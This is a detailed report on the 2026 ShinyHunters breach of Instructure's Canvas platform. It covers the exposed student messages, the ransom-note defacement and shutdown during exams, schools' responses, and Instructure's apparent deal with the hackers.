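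### Why messages matter without passwords

Many names and email addresses at universities are already public, so for most people the loss of account data is a nuisance. The loss of messages is more serious. SecureWorld wrote that Canvas messages frequently mention medical conditions and requests for disability accommodations. They may also concern Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education, under which students can complain of sexual harassment. SecureWorld gave no figures for how common such messages are, and the California centre only rated them as high risk.

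In September Instructure gave the University of Melbourne data confirming that the hackers had taken seven years of messages. By 22 October the university had contacted a small number of students because information they had shared might increase their risk of identity theft. It was still analysing the data, so the number could rise. It also offered support to anyone with urgent safety concerns, giving domestic violence and court orders as examples. The university didn't report that anyone had come to harm.

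Many of the messages could be sensitive even if few people are at risk of identity theft. Software can search millions of messages for passport numbers, but it is much harder to find every student who explained an absence by describing a violent partner. Someone hiding from that partner might be in more danger from a passing mention of a new address than from a stolen ID number. Schools can't make a leaked diagnosis or disciplinary complaint private again the way they can reset a password.

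The slow review made these risks harder to manage. According to Portland State, Instructure was still analysing the messages in July and aimed to give schools the results in late September. So for about five months, a school could give students general advice but couldn't tell a particular student which of their messages the hackers had.

The University of Auckland called phishing tailored with the stolen data "the most likely consequence" of the breach, Information Age reported. In phishing, a scammer impersonates a trusted person or organisation to obtain information or money. An ordinary scam email might ask thousands of people to log in to a fake Canvas page. With the stolen data, a scammer could write to one student under a lecturer's name, mention the right course and continue a real conversation about a late essay. The absence of passwords from the stolen data offers little protection,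 because the email is meant to get the student to type one in.

Children may find such messages especially hard to recognise. The US Federal Trade Commission warned of fake Canvas texts and emails and advised people to alert their children, according to National Law Review's *ShinyHunters Hit Instructure + Downs Canvas Learning Management System* (2026). The California centre called student ID numbers a first step towards long-term identity theft and advised parents to freeze their children's credit, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in a child's name. The precaution is reasonable, but a thief would normally also need a date of birth or a Social Security number, and Instructure found no sign that the hackers had taken either from account records.

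The Canvas breach differs from the 2024 breach of PowerSchool, another company that holds American school records, mainly in the kind of data exposed. According to On EdTech, the PowerSchool attack reached fewer institutions but exposed Social Security numbers, home addresses and medical records for tens of millions of users. Doug Levin, who directs a nonprofit that helps schools prevent cyberattacks, told Education Week (2026) that the group had last called its members together in this way over PowerSchool. The PowerSchool data probably posed a greater risk of identity theft. The risk from the Canvas messages is harder to predict because it depends on what each person wrote.

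Some early reassurances overlooked this. In North Carolina, New Hanover County Schools told families that any leaked information was minor, according to Carolina Public Press, but the district's own list of compromised data included messages between users. "Minor" fairly describes a name and a student number, but in early May the district had no good basis for applying it to the messages, whose contents Instructure was still analysing in July.

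### Reports of misuse

No school or authority appears to have confirmed a case in which someone used the stolen data against a student or teacher. The closest case was reported to the Hong Kong police in May. A resident saw a pop-up message that Canvas needed repair, with a phone number that led to a scammer offering fake technical support, Yu reported. The police linked it to the leak, but a scammer could do this without any stolen data. A few days later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner said there was no evidence of actual losses, according to the public broadcaster RTHK (2026).

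On 8 May the California centre said that the hackers were using leaked names for credential stuffing, which means trying passwords stolen from one website on accounts at another. It gave no evidence. Names alone wouldn't be enough, because the hackers would need passwords from an earlier breach, which they could match to the email addresses from Canvas. The centre's advice to change any reused password is sound either way.

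The data doesn't seem to have appeared in public. MIT said in its *Canvas Security Incident Update* that it had no information that its data had been released, and the University of Melbourne understood in October that its data was not public. A large public leak would be hard to miss because breach-tracking services look for such files, and one of them had indexed the sample from Instructure's 2025 breach. Private misuse is much harder to rule out. The hackers could have kept a copy despite promising to delete the data, and someone who receives a convincing phishing email usually can't tell where the sender got the details.

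## The ransom note of 7 May and the shutdown during exams

At 5:15 pm Eastern Time on Wednesday 6 May, Instructure marked the incident "Resolved" on its status page. It wrote that Canvas was fully operational, that it was "not seeing any ongoing unauthorized activity", and that this would be its last update there. Pingoru's copy of the notices shows that the company had already called the incident "contained" on 2 May, although KrebsOnSecurity quotes that word as part of the 6 May statement.

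Schools passed on the good news. UMass Amherst's running log, *Updates and Information About the Instructure Security Incident* (2026), shows that the university reposted the notice for staff and students at 8:15 am on 7 May and reported that Canvas was unavailable at 4:15 pm.

The notice may have honestly described what Instructure could see. But customers reasonably took "Resolved" to mean that the danger had passed, and Canvas still had a flaw that the hackers exploited the next day.

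### 7 May, hour by hour

Sources disagree about exactly when the ransom note appeared. On EdTech put the first sightings on Thursday morning, and KrebsOnSecurity put them around midday. *What we know about the Canvas hack* (Park, Maruf and Tucker, 2026) reported that a University of Washington student saw the note at about noon, which would be 3 pm Eastern if the student meant Seattle time. *Canvas* (2026), a support notice from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, dates the first errors there to about 4 pm Eastern. Different time zones probably explain some of the disagreement, and the afternoon times fit best with what Instructure did next.

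Users who tried to log in found a black screen with a message from ShinyHunters. The group wrote that it had breached Instructure "(again)" and that the company had ignored the hackers and done "some 'security patches'" instead of getting in touch. The note invited the schools on an accompanying list to negotiate by the end of 12 May. A student at the University of Pennsylvania who was revising for finals was logged out without seeing the message, according to Park and colleagues.

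Instructure then took the whole platform offline, probably between 4:15 and 4:30 pm Eastern, judging from the two universities' notices. Another message replaced the ransom note: "Canvas is currently undergoing scheduled maintenance. Check back soon."

*Canvas is Available for Most Users* (2026), a copy of Instructure's status notices made by the outage-tracking service IsDown, covers the rest of the evening. At 4:41 pm Eastern, Instructure wrote only that it was investigating an issue. At 7:37 pm it said it had put Canvas into maintenance mode and expected to be "up soon". That was still the latest news nearly two hours later, when UAA IT Services' *Canvas Outage* (2026) quoted it to users at the University of Alaska Anchorage. At 11:17 pm Instructure announced that Canvas was available again for most users. Canvas Beta and Canvas Test, the copies schools use to try out changes, stayed offline.

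Instructure's shutdown of Canvas lasted about seven hours for most users. Many schools went without it for much longer because they didn't restore access when the company did.

The "scheduled maintenance" message annoyed people almost as much as the outage. Dipan Mann of the security firm Cloudskope, commenting under the KrebsOnSecurity article, said it appeared at 4:20 pm, 21 minutes before Instructure acknowledged a problem on its status page. Mann thought the gap was deliberate because the two pages run on separate systems and someone had to update each one. Another possibility is that Canvas shows the same stock message whenever it goes into maintenance mode. Either way, the message was false, and many of the students reading it had just seen a ransom note on the same page.

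### How the note reached the login pages

In the second intrusion, as in the first, the hackers started from a Free-For-Teacher account and used stored cross-site scripting. This time, according to On EdTech's account of the May webinar, the flaw was in the discussion feature, where teachers and students post messages.

From there the hackers gained access to custom themes, the function that lets a school display Canvas in its own colours and with its own logo. A theme can include a CSS file, which contains instructions for how the browser should display a page. Such a file can set the colour of a heading, but it can also hide everything on the page and show text on a black background instead. The hackers added their own CSS file to the themes of roughly 300 accounts, and Canvas then automatically displayed the ransom note to anyone who opened those schools' pages.

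On EdTech's report doesn't identify whose login the code used. Changing a school's theme normally requires an administrator's powers, so changing 300 of them would require either many administrators or somebody with power over all of them. In April the hackers had used a customer service employee's login, and something similar probably happened in May.

The press described the defacement slightly differently from Instructure. Quartz (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that the hackers had injected an HTML file, which holds a page's text and structure rather than its appearance. Instructure's account should carry more weight because the company could examine the file. Reports also differ on which pages changed. Most mention the login page, while Instructure referred to pages that appeared when some people "were logged in". Both descriptions may be right, since a theme can cover both kinds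 of page.

The defaced login pages are weaker evidence of a deep breach than they seemed on 8 May, because someone can plant a style sheet through the themes function without touching a server or a database. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security firm ThreatLocker, reasonably argued at the time that anyone able to deface login systems might well have reached servers and sensitive databases, according to The Straits Times' *Canvas cyberattack*. Instructure's fact sheet rules out any further theft in the second attack, but in the webinar the company said only that it had "no evidence" of one.

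Instructure also says that it detected and disabled the attack about ten minutes after it began. TechRadar's *Canvas school login portals hacked as Instructure hack apparently gets even worse* (2026), drawing on BleepingComputer, reports that the note was visible for about half an hour. If the University of Washington sighting was at 3 pm Eastern, more than an hour passed between it and the shutdown. The ten minutes may cover only the time until Instructure cut off the hackers, and the altered pages may have stayed up for some time afterwards. The company hasn't published the logs that would settle the question.

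TechRadar also reports about 330 institutions, while Instructure reports roughly 300 accounts. The figures are close enough to describe the same event. An "account" here is a school's own area of Canvas, not one person's login, so the units are nearly the same, and "roughly 300" could easily be 330 rounded down. Several institutions, such as a group of colleges, can also share one account, which would make the number of institutions slightly higher.

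On either figure, the note appeared at about 4% of the more than 8,000 institutions that use Canvas. Instructure's shutdown cut off access for all the others. As far as anyone has reported, the hackers could not shut Canvas down themselves.

The shutdown may still have been the right decision. Instructure had told customers the day before that it saw no intruders, so it had little reason to be confident that it hadn't missed anything else. Hackers who could replace a login page with a ransom note might also have been able to replace it with a fake login form and collect passwords, which would have been far worse than an evening without Canvas. Instructure could perhaps have disabled custom themes everywhere and left the rest of Canvas running, but it would have had to assume, during exams, that the hackers had reached nothing else.

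### Whether the first fix was too narrow

Phil Hill, the analyst who writes On EdTech, thinks Instructure should have found the second flaw itself. Programmers who find one flaw are supposed to look for the same mistake elsewhere, which is called variant analysis. If hidden code could get through in a support ticket, it might also get through in a discussion post, a comment or a file preview. The company had most of a week between the first repairs and the second attack, and CrowdStrike was already working on the incident. Hill concludes from the 7 May attack that Instructure more likely "shipped a narrow patch and called it done".

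Instructure gave a different account in the webinar. It said the second flaw was a separate vulnerability, with its own path through the code, that had let the hackers get around an otherwise working fix. On 8 May, however, the company had written that the hackers exploited "the same issue that led to the unauthorized access the prior week". The two statements are compatible if "issue" meant the free accounts rather than the flaw in the code, but a customer reading the 8 May statement would have concluded that the original fix had failed.

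Quartz reported that a member of ShinyHunters told TechCrunch the defacement was unrelated to the earlier hack. That might mean only that the group had used a different flaw, which would be consistent with the webinar. It can't mean much more, since in the note the group boasted of a second breach, and Instructure says the same attackers used a Free-For-Teacher account both times.

Hill has the stronger argument, but the better reason for it is that Free-For-Teacher stayed open after the first attack. The second attack doesn't prove that nobody looked, because even a thorough search can miss something in a system as large as Canvas. Instructure suspended Free-For-Teacher on 8 May, after the hackers had used it twice, and then said that the suspension gave it the confidence to restore Canvas. If the company already knew by 2 May where the first attack had started, it could have suspended the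 service then. Teachers who relied on the free version would have lost it for a while, but that would have been a small disruption compared with shutting everybody out during finals.

### What happened to exams

Canvas went down on the afternoon of Thursday 7 May, when many American universities had exams scheduled for the next morning. Some of those exams were to be held on Canvas, but universities also moved many that weren't, because students couldn't open their notes. Baylor University's *Update on Canvas, Finals Tomorrow (Friday)* (2026) gives this reason for delaying Friday's finals. Baylor also asked its teachers to send students any study materials they had on their own computers. The University of Massachusetts Dartmouth postponed its Friday and Saturday exams to give students time to review what they hadn't been able to open, according to WTOP News' *A Canvas outage tied to a cyberattack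 has wreaked havoc* (2026).

At 8:30 pm on 7 May, while Canvas was still down, Penn State's provost told students that the university did not expect a solution within 24 hours, and cancelled all tests at the Pollock Testing Center that night and on Friday. Instructure's public notices had given no estimate more specific than "soon", and the university could not have known that Canvas would be back in less than three hours.

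The university had some substitutes ready (Penn State, 2026). Teachers could email their students and submit grades through LionPATH, the student records system, which doesn't depend on Canvas. They could also look up marks in a separate data service, whose last reliable copy of the Canvas gradebook dated from 7 pm on 6 May. For work that students couldn't finish, teachers could change the format, extend the deadline, defer the grade or let students keep their current one. Students graduating that weekend with a deferred grade could take part in the ceremony but couldn't receive a degree until the grade was settled. Penn State reopened Canvas by 1:30 pm on 8 May, with some connected services to follow.

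The University of Illinois went further. That evening its provost, Coleman (2026), announced in *All final exams & assignments scheduled for Friday, Saturday, and Sunday are postponed* that the delay applied even to classes that didn't use Canvas, for the sake of consistency. Campus leaders also decided to delay reactivating Canvas to evaluate the risk first, according to the University of Illinois' *Canvas impacted by nationwide security incident* (2026). Its technical staff restored a connection only on the evening of 8 May, and wanted until the middle of the next day to check that Canvas was safe to use. In the meantime, the provost explained in the University of Illinois' *Update on Canvas outage and next steps* (2026) that Friday's exams would take place on Sunday if Canvas was back by 4 pm on Saturday, and that otherwise the university would look for another way to end the semester.

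Canvas came back just before noon on Saturday, so Friday's exams moved to Sunday 10 May. The provost acknowledged in the University of Illinois' *Canvas at Illinois has been restored* (2026) that this was Mother's Day and a day of religious observance for some students and staff. But students had travel plans and jobs to start, and some teaching contracts ended on 16 May. The university offered alternatives to those who couldn't come on Sunday. Illinois was without Canvas for about 44 hours, and Instructure's shutdown accounts for only about seven of them.

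School districts tended to wait longest to reopen Canvas. Howard County in Maryland kept it closed while older pupils prepared for Advanced Placement exams, the national tests that can earn them college credit. An outside body, the College Board, provides the exams, so the district's problem was helping pupils revise without Canvas. HCPSS's *May 2026 Instructure/Canvas Security Breach Updates* (2026) pointed families to the College Board's practice materials and to practice tests from the county library. HCPSS's *Access to Canvas to Resume May 10, 2026* (2026) gave the planned reopening time as 5 pm on Sunday 10 May, with some accounts returning before others.

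Two neighbouring districts kept Canvas off for longer. Harford County Public Schools waited until 13 May as a precaution, although Instructure had restored access days earlier, according to the district's *Canvas Update* (2026). Montgomery County still had Canvas disabled on the evening of 12 May, according to The MoCo Show's *MCPS Shares New Update on Canvas Cybersecurity Incident*. When the service returned, the district gave teachers until 18 May to submit grades and promised that report cards would not be affected (MCPS (2026)).

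On the afternoon of 7 May, North Carolina's state education department (NCDPI) told schools that the breach was evidently still going on and that the system was "not safe to use", then cut off the shared login through which pupils and staff reach Canvas (NCDPI 2026). It restored the service at 4 pm on 11 May, after Instructure passed on an interim CrowdStrike assessment that found no continuing signs of compromise, according to NCDPI's message to schools. NCDPI let each district choose when to readmit its own users.

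Outside the United States, the effect of the shutdown depended heavily on local time. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times listed the University of Oslo, Adelaide University and several institutions in Singapore among those with problems. In Oslo the shutdown lasted from about 10:15 pm until 5:15 am, so most students would have slept through it. In Adelaide it lasted from about 5:45 am until 12:45 pm on Friday 8 May, covering the whole working morning. The report doesn't mention any rescheduled exams at either university. The most likely disruptions at Adelaide were a morning without access to lecture materials and trouble submitting work due before lunch.

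The shutdown had little effect at Duke University. Access was intermittent on Thursday, but undergraduates had already finished their finals, Carolina Public Press reported. At Southeastern Louisiana University, Canvas was back for students on Thursday night and officials expected no disruption to exams, according to Kelley (2026), in *Cyberattack on Canvas hits students nationwide*.

| Institution | When Canvas returned for its users (local time) | Time since the shutdown |
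|---|---|---|
| Most users, according to Instructure | 7 May, 11:17 pm Eastern | About 7 hours |
| UMass Amherst | 8 May, 8:30 am | About 16 hours |
| Penn State | 8 May, by 1:30 pm | About 21 hours |
| UW–Madison | 8 May, 6 pm | About 27 hours |
| University of Illinois | 9 May, just before noon | About 44 hours |
| Howard County schools (HCPSS) | 10 May, from 5 pm | About 3 days |
| North Carolina's statewide service (NCDPI) | 11 May, 4 pm | About 4 days |
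| Harford County Public Schools | 13 May, before school | More than 5 days |

Some schools took longer to reopen Canvas because they first had to prepare its connections to their student records and outside tools. Many schools had also just seen an official all-clear fail within a day. Doug Levin, the school security specialist, said that some districts were keeping people out because they weren't confident in the platform's security, while others carried on and watched closely. He thought Instructure had not told them enough to judge for themselves (Langreo and Prothero, 2026, *A Cyberattack on Canvas Could Cause Lasting Aftershocks for Schools*). UMass Amherst did its own safety review and still reopened by breakfast, so caution alone needn't have taken days. A university with final exams that morning also had a much stronger reason to hurry than a school district with a month of term left.

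### Did the attack paralyse thousands of schools?

Thousands of institutions lost Canvas at once on 7 May because Instructure put every copy of it into maintenance mode. A popular summary is that the attack paralysed thousands of schools, and that number is about right.

For most users the platform was down for one evening, and in Europe for one night, so "paralysed" is too strong. New York City's school district, which has about a million pupils, counted only seven affected schools. Universities in the middle of finals reacted differently. Southern Methodist University had Canvas back on Thursday night but still moved Friday's exams to Sunday, and James Madison University moved some of Friday's exams to the following Wednesday. Others changed nothing. Reporters and universities have named perhaps a couple of dozen institutions that moved or cancelled exams. The true number is surely higher,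 but nobody appears to have counted, and there is no sign that it runs to thousands.

The word is still fair for some people. Illinois stopped all its final exams and assignments for a weekend. Park and colleagues reported that the trouble at Kent State University spread to tuition billing and financial aid. A student at the University of California, Riverside, missed a quiz. An outage of unknown length also does damage that a seven-hour outage announced in advance would not, because universities have to decide the night before whether to hold exams. Penn State cancelled its tests because it thought the outage might last more than a day. If Instructure had been able to say at 8 pm that it expected Canvas to be back by midnight, some of those exams might have gone ahead.

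Some students welcomed the extra time. A Georgetown student who had nearly finished her papers told CNN that the extensions were helping her a little. A Northwestern senior who expected a professor to cancel an exam looked forward to "more room to breathe" over the weekend.

### How prepared the schools were

On 8 May more than 950 members of the IT association EDUCAUSE joined an online discussion of the attack. EDUCAUSE Review's summary shows that institutions had no common plan. Some had cut the links between Canvas and their student records until finals were over, while others had kept them, with closer monitoring, because cutting them during finals would cause other problems. Both choices are defensible, and nobody could say which was safer without better information from Instructure.

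The most useful part of the summary is a list of precautions for teachers. They should export a list of students with their email addresses, agree on another way to reach them, and put course materials in a shared folder. They should also download ungraded work and save the gradebook as a spreadsheet. If an exam can't be held on Canvas, students could give an online presentation or email a paper.

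Nearly all of this has to happen while Canvas is working, because a teacher can't export the class list once the login page has gone black. Professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched for their students' email addresses because they normally reached them through Canvas announcements, a student told Park and colleagues. Montclair State University offered its staff a planning document and drop-in help over Zoom, but its *When Canvas Isn't Available* (2026) seems to be written for an outage already under way.

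The EDUCAUSE discussion wasn't a survey, and the people who joined it were probably more worried than average, so it can't show how many universities had a working plan. In *Canvas is back online, but questions — and final exam disruptions — linger* (Treisman, 2026), Rachel Tobac, chief executive of the security training company SocialProof Security, said the week had shown that many institutions had no clear plan for keeping in touch and sharing materials without Canvas. The individual cases partly support her claim. Penn State had a copy of the gradebook and a separate email system, which are what a plan should contain, but even Penn State had no quick substitute for a test that students were supposed to take on Canvas.

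Damon Linker, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Treisman that competing systems were probably no safer, but he was considering keeping grades on paper as well. On the Thursday, he had promised to move the course readings to a service such as Dropbox if Canvas was still down in the morning. Canvas came back shortly before 9 am. A second copy of the readings would have spared those students an anxious night, and making one would take a teacher perhaps an hour at the start of term.

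### What Instructure told its customers

For most of the week, Instructure informed the public about the attack only through short notices on a page for reporting technical faults. On the evening of 7 May, schools had to explain the situation to their students with little help. Hill gives the example of Baylor, which told its users at 5:22 pm that Canvas was down nationwide and that they shouldn't respond to anything in it. More than an hour later, Instructure announced only that it had put the platform into maintenance mode and hoped to be back soon.

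Instructure published a proper page of questions and answers late on Friday 8 May. On EdTech welcomed it but noted that it came days late and carried no executive's name. Hill compared it with the company's response to a 2012 outage that badly slowed Canvas for about a third of its customers. Josh Coates, then chief executive, signed a public apology: "We are embarrassed. We are sorry. We will do better." A cyberattack is harder to talk about than a slow website, since the police are involved and careless detail can help the attackers, but Instructure could still have said on Thursday evening that hackers had altered some pages and that it had shut Canvas down itself.

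A few days later the current chief executive, Steve Daly, did apologise. He said the company had wanted to establish the facts before speaking, and admitted that "we got the balance wrong" and "went quiet when you needed consistent updates". He promised another update within 48 hours and a single page where customers could find everything the company knew.

The apology was plain and probably sincere, but it addressed only Instructure's silence. Instructure had also said the incident was resolved when it wasn't, and had called an emergency shutdown scheduled maintenance. If it had been holding back until it had the facts right, it would have published neither statement.

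The webinar of 18 May partly repaired this for technical staff, but the speakers did not mention the students who couldn't reach their assignments or the exams that universities had moved. Hill suspects that lawyers influenced this omission, because a company facing lawsuits has reason not to describe in detail the harm it may have caused. Universities had already described that harm publicly in their messages to students, so Instructure's silence probably protected it very little.

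## The agreement with the hackers

ShinyHunters put Instructure on its leak site on 3 May and gave it until 6 May to pay, a short deadline by the group's own standards. On Shinywire, a website launched at about the same time to pressure victims into paying, organisations had seven days to open talks before the group published everything it had stolen from them, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026).

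On 5 May the hackers posted a list of schools whose data they claimed to hold and complained that Instructure hadn't contacted them, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). The first deadline passed without a leak. In *Deal reached with hackers to delete data*, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the group moved the deadline to 12 May and indicated that some schools had begun to negotiate.

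The hackers had a reason to say this whether or not it was true, since a school that thinks others are paying is more likely to pay. But the claim has some independent support. On 7 May a source close to the investigation told KrebsOnSecurity that a number of universities had already approached the group about paying, and Reuters reported the next day that schools were in contact with the hackers. No school is known to have paid.

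Offering schools separate deals gave the hackers two chances to sell the same promise. It also put pressure on Instructure to reach an agreement, since its customers might otherwise start paying the hackers themselves. Rebecca Moody, head of data research at the review website Comparitech, told Cybersecurity Dive that the threats to individual schools had probably pushed the company towards a deal.

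The schools were in a poor position to bargain. They had until 12 May to decide, but Instructure would not be able to tell them exactly what the hackers had until months later. The hackers' own list was unreliable, so a school that trusted it could have paid them to delete data they had never taken.

Doug Levin told Langreo and Prothero that the demands disappeared from the leak site later on 7 May, after the ransom note had appeared. The samples of stolen data disappeared too. If this means talks had begun, the defacement and the shutdown during finals may have led to them that afternoon, after four days of threats had failed to. Talks could also have started earlier, because neither side has said when they first spoke.

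The whole leak site went offline on Monday 11 May, and several experts suspected the FBI, according to The Record's *Instructure pays ransom after Canvas incident as Congress announces investigation*. The next day the site was up and only the Instructure listing was gone, according to TechCrunch's *Instructure strikes deal with hackers who breached it twice* (2026), which doesn't fit a police seizure as the reason the listing disappeared.

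### What the two sides said they had agreed

Instructure announced the agreement late on 11 May, a day before the extended deadline. It said the hackers had returned the data and supplied "digital confirmation of data destruction (shred logs)". It also said it had "been informed" that nobody would extort its customers over the incident, "publicly or otherwise". The agreement covered every affected customer, so schools did not need to deal with the hackers themselves.

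That last point was the most useful for schools because it spared them from having to make a decision with little information. The promise about extortion was weaker than it might look, because Instructure was passing on the hackers' assurance and offered no guarantee of its own.

"Returned" is also an odd word for copied data, since Instructure never lost the originals and presumably received a copy of the hackers' copy. That could still have been useful, because a company that has the stolen files can work out whose messages they contain instead of reconstructing the theft from its own access records. Instructure hasn't said whether its later review relied on the returned files.

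The company admitted that there is "never complete certainty when dealing with cyber criminals", and said it had wanted to give customers more peace of mind. PC Gamer's *Teaching software company strikes a deal with hackers*, citing the BBC, attributes this sentence to an earlier version of the incident page, which suggests that Instructure later removed it.

The hackers published their own statement on 13 May. They said they had nothing to add about "the LMS company", that they weren't seeking money from affected institutions, and that "the data is nonexistent". They also asked schools to stop contacting them, according to Cyber Daily's *Instructure breach* (2026). Some schools had apparently kept trying to negotiate after Instructure told them they didn't need to.

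This matches the group's promise on its leak site that it will delete the data of victims who settle, take them off the site and never attack or contact them again. ShinyHunters kept the visible part of this promise, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody outside the group can see whether it deleted the data.

### Whether Instructure paid, and how much

Instructure has not publicly confirmed a payment. Its spokesperson, Brian Watkins, wouldn't answer TechCrunch's questions about the agreement or comment beyond the published statement.

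Several news organisations nevertheless reported a payment as fact, although the passages they quote from Instructure's statement don't mention money. The Record wrote that Instructure had confirmed its decision to pay, KrebsOnSecurity added a similar line to its article on the night of the announcement, and the BBC reported that the company had paid the hackers not to publish the data. CyberScoop was more exact, writing that the company "didn't outright say it paid a ransom". Chan also reported that Instructure had given no details, including whether a payment was involved.

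Even so, the reporters who wrote "paid" are probably right. ShinyHunters steals data for money, had threatened to publish this data the next day, and says victims who settle get exactly this treatment. It is hard to think of anything else Instructure could have offered. Kurtis Minder, a ransomware negotiator, told Reuters it was "fair to conclude that some money was sent". The money might have come from an insurer or passed through a negotiating firm, so Instructure could truthfully say it had sent nothing itself even if the hackers were paid.

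Paying would have carried little legal risk for the company. Paying hackers for a promise to delete data is legal in the United States unless the recipient is under sanctions, and no government has sanctioned ShinyHunters, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Insurers usually send their clients to a particular response firm. Some of these firms refuse to arrange payments, while others employ people who negotiate with the hackers, one of whom the FBI arrested in October in its ShinyHunters investigation.

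No established source gives the sum. A figure of $10 million has circulated, but it is a guess at how much the hackers could have demanded at most, and victims often pay less than hackers first ask. *Canvas Hack Threatens University* (2026), an article in The Mancunion, a Manchester student newspaper, attributes the estimate to Luke Irwin, a cybersecurity expert at Aegis. The article wrongly describes the hackers locking the website with an encryption key.

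The $10 million figure could be right. By October the FBI put the group's takings for 2026 at more than $70 million, and $10 million would be less than a seventh of that. But the total is equally consistent with a payment of $1 million.

### Why a deletion log can't prove that no copy exists

Deleting a file normally removes only the computer's record of where the file is stored. The contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them, and recovery software can often find them. A shredding program first overwrites the contents with meaningless data, sometimes several times, and can print a line for each file and each pass. The "shred logs" Instructure received are presumably records of this kind, but the company hasn't published them.

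The simplest problem is that a log is a text file that anyone can write. The hackers could have listed every stolen file with a convincing deletion time without deleting any of them.

A genuine log would also be weak evidence that the hackers had deleted every copy. If they had kept the Canvas data on both a rented server and a portable drive, they could shred the server's copy and send Instructure an accurate log of the process, leaving the drive untouched. Copying a file leaves no mark on the file itself, so even an expert with full access to the server might find no sign that the drive existed.

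More elaborate evidence would have had the same problem. The hackers could have included a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, for Instructure to compare with its own records, but a match would have shown only that they had once held the real file. A video or live demonstration of the deletion would have shown only that one copy was deleted. To confirm that no other copies existed, Instructure would have needed to know about every device the hackers had used and everyone they had dealt with.

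Some of the data had certainly reached people outside the group before the deal. The hackers had posted samples, which any visitor to the site could have saved, and TechCrunch had seen some of the stolen data, including private messages. So the group's statement that the data was "nonexistent" could at best have been true of its own copies. IDM calculated in *Instructure Strikes Deal with Canvas Hackers over Stolen Data* that criminals had held the data for at least 12 days before the agreement.

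A 2025 U.S. criminal case shows how such assurances can work in practice. According to the charging document, *United States of America v. Matthew D. Lane* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), Lane demanded $200,000 from a telecommunications company in April 2024 over data stolen from it in 2022. The company was puzzled because an earlier message from the same account had told it not to pay anyone, as several copies were "floating around". Lane replied that a former member of the group had taken the data and that the group had since "dealt with" that person. He claimed that "we are the only ones with a copy of this data now", then threatened the company's executives and employees. A few days later, he cut the demand to $75,000.

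The ransomware gang LockBit, a different group, had made much the same promise to its victims. When Britain's National Crime Agency broke into the gang's systems, police found data that victims had paid to have deleted, according to Codekeeper's *Instructure pays hackers after Canvas breach*, which summarises a BBC report.

The best reason to think ShinyHunters might keep its word is that its business depends on victims believing that payment works. One well-documented betrayal could cost it more than a second ransom would bring in. Dissent (2025) reported in *A guilty plea in the PowerSchool case still leaves unanswered questions* that sources who knew the group had never seen it extort a victim twice. Dissent, the pseudonymous author of the news site DataBreaches.net, has followed the group for years.

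This record deserves some weight, but different people have taken control of the ShinyHunters name since the group's early years, as police arrested its original members. Concern for reputation also discourages only cheating that victims can notice. If a member kept a private copy of the data and sold it quietly, or used it to write convincing phishing emails, nobody could easily trace the harm to the broken promise. A member who had left the group would have even less reason to protect its name.

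### PowerSchool paid, and its customers got new demands

The obvious precedent was the 2024 breach of PowerSchool, a school records company. A hacker got in with the login of someone who worked for the company, as happened at Instructure.

Lane, the same person as in the telecommunications case, used a contractor's login to enter PowerSchool's network in September 2024. According to U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors, who refer to the company only as "Victim 2", Lane rented a server in Ukraine on 19 December and had the data moved there the next day. On 28 December PowerSchool received a demand for 30 bitcoin, then worth about $2.85 million. The sender threatened to leak data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers.

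PowerSchool paid quickly and later admitted it, but never disclosed how much. On or about 6 May 2025, a little over four months after the first demand, North Carolina's education department and some school districts received new demands that appeared to involve the same data. The sender included samples, asked for 25 bitcoin and gave the state 72 hours to send a negotiator.

It isn't clear who sent the demands to the districts. Langreo and Prothero write that "the hacker" then contacted the districts, while TechCrunch attributes the demands to another crime group. The email opened with "Hello, we are ShinyHunters", but its address used the name of a different well-known hacker, and Dissent points out that anyone could have created the account. Prosecutors charged Lane only over the break-in and the misuse of the contractor's login, not over these demands or even the original one. Lane signed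 a plea agreement two weeks after the emails went out, and Dissent thinks someone in that position was unlikely to start a new extortion campaign.

Lane agreed to forfeit about $161,000 as the proceeds of both crimes. Dissent calculates that no more than $75,000 of this came from the telecommunications company, which leaves at least about $85,000 from PowerSchool, a small fraction of the $2.85 million demanded. PowerSchool may have negotiated a much lower payment, or Lane may have received a small share while a partner took the rest. A partner could also have kept a copy of the data, which would explain the later demands without Lane's involvement, though this is speculation.

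It is also unclear whether the second campaign made any money. The bitcoin address in the emails received four deposits on 4 June 2025, worth about $1 million in total, but nobody has shown that the money came from schools. It left the address the same day.

The uncertainty about the sender makes the case more worrying for Canvas users. If Lane didn't send the emails, the data had spread beyond the person who stole it, and no promise from that person could have protected the schools. PowerSchool's payment may have prevented a public leak in January 2025, but it didn't get rid of every copy.

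### Pennsylvania didn't pay, and its files were published

The University of Pennsylvania did not pay the $1 million ransom that ShinyHunters demanded, a spokesperson for the group told the student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, in February 2026. On 5 March the hackers published 461 megabytes of the university's data, according to KrebsOnSecurity. The thousands of files included donor records and internal memos.

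ShinyHunters does carry out its threats, so two months later Instructure would have had good reason to take the 12 May deadline seriously. The hackers claimed to have nearly 8,000 times as much data from Canvas as they had published from Penn.

Refusing to pay did have advantages for Penn. It kept its money, and it could see exactly what had come out, so it could warn the people in the files without relying on the hackers' account of what they had. Nobody can later threaten to release files that are already public. But the donors' information was published, which a ransom is meant to prevent, and they had no say in the decision.

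The two cases show that refusing ShinyHunters can lead to publication within weeks, and that paying a hacker can leave copies in circulation that resurface months later. They don't establish which choice is better in general, because Penn was deciding mainly about its own records, while PowerSchool and Instructure held records for thousands of other institutions, which gave the hackers many more people to threaten if the first victim refused.

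### The case for paying and the case against

A company has few options once hackers have stolen its data. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security firm Illumio, told Cyber Daily that the customers of a breached company are the real victims but don't get a strong say in whether it pays.

Instructure had a stronger case for paying than most companies because many Canvas users are children. If the hackers had published the children's messages, classmates could have read them, and classmates are much more likely to be interested in them than a distant criminal is.

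A single settlement also had advantages over thousands of separate ones. The hackers had already told schools how to negotiate for themselves, and some might have done so if Instructure had refused to settle. Suppose 80 institutions, about 1% of those that use Canvas, had each paid $100,000. The hackers would have made $8 million, the other 99% would still have faced a leak, and only schools with money to spare could have protected their students. By settling for everyone, Instructure may even have reduced the total the hackers received, but that depends on the price, which the company has kept secret.

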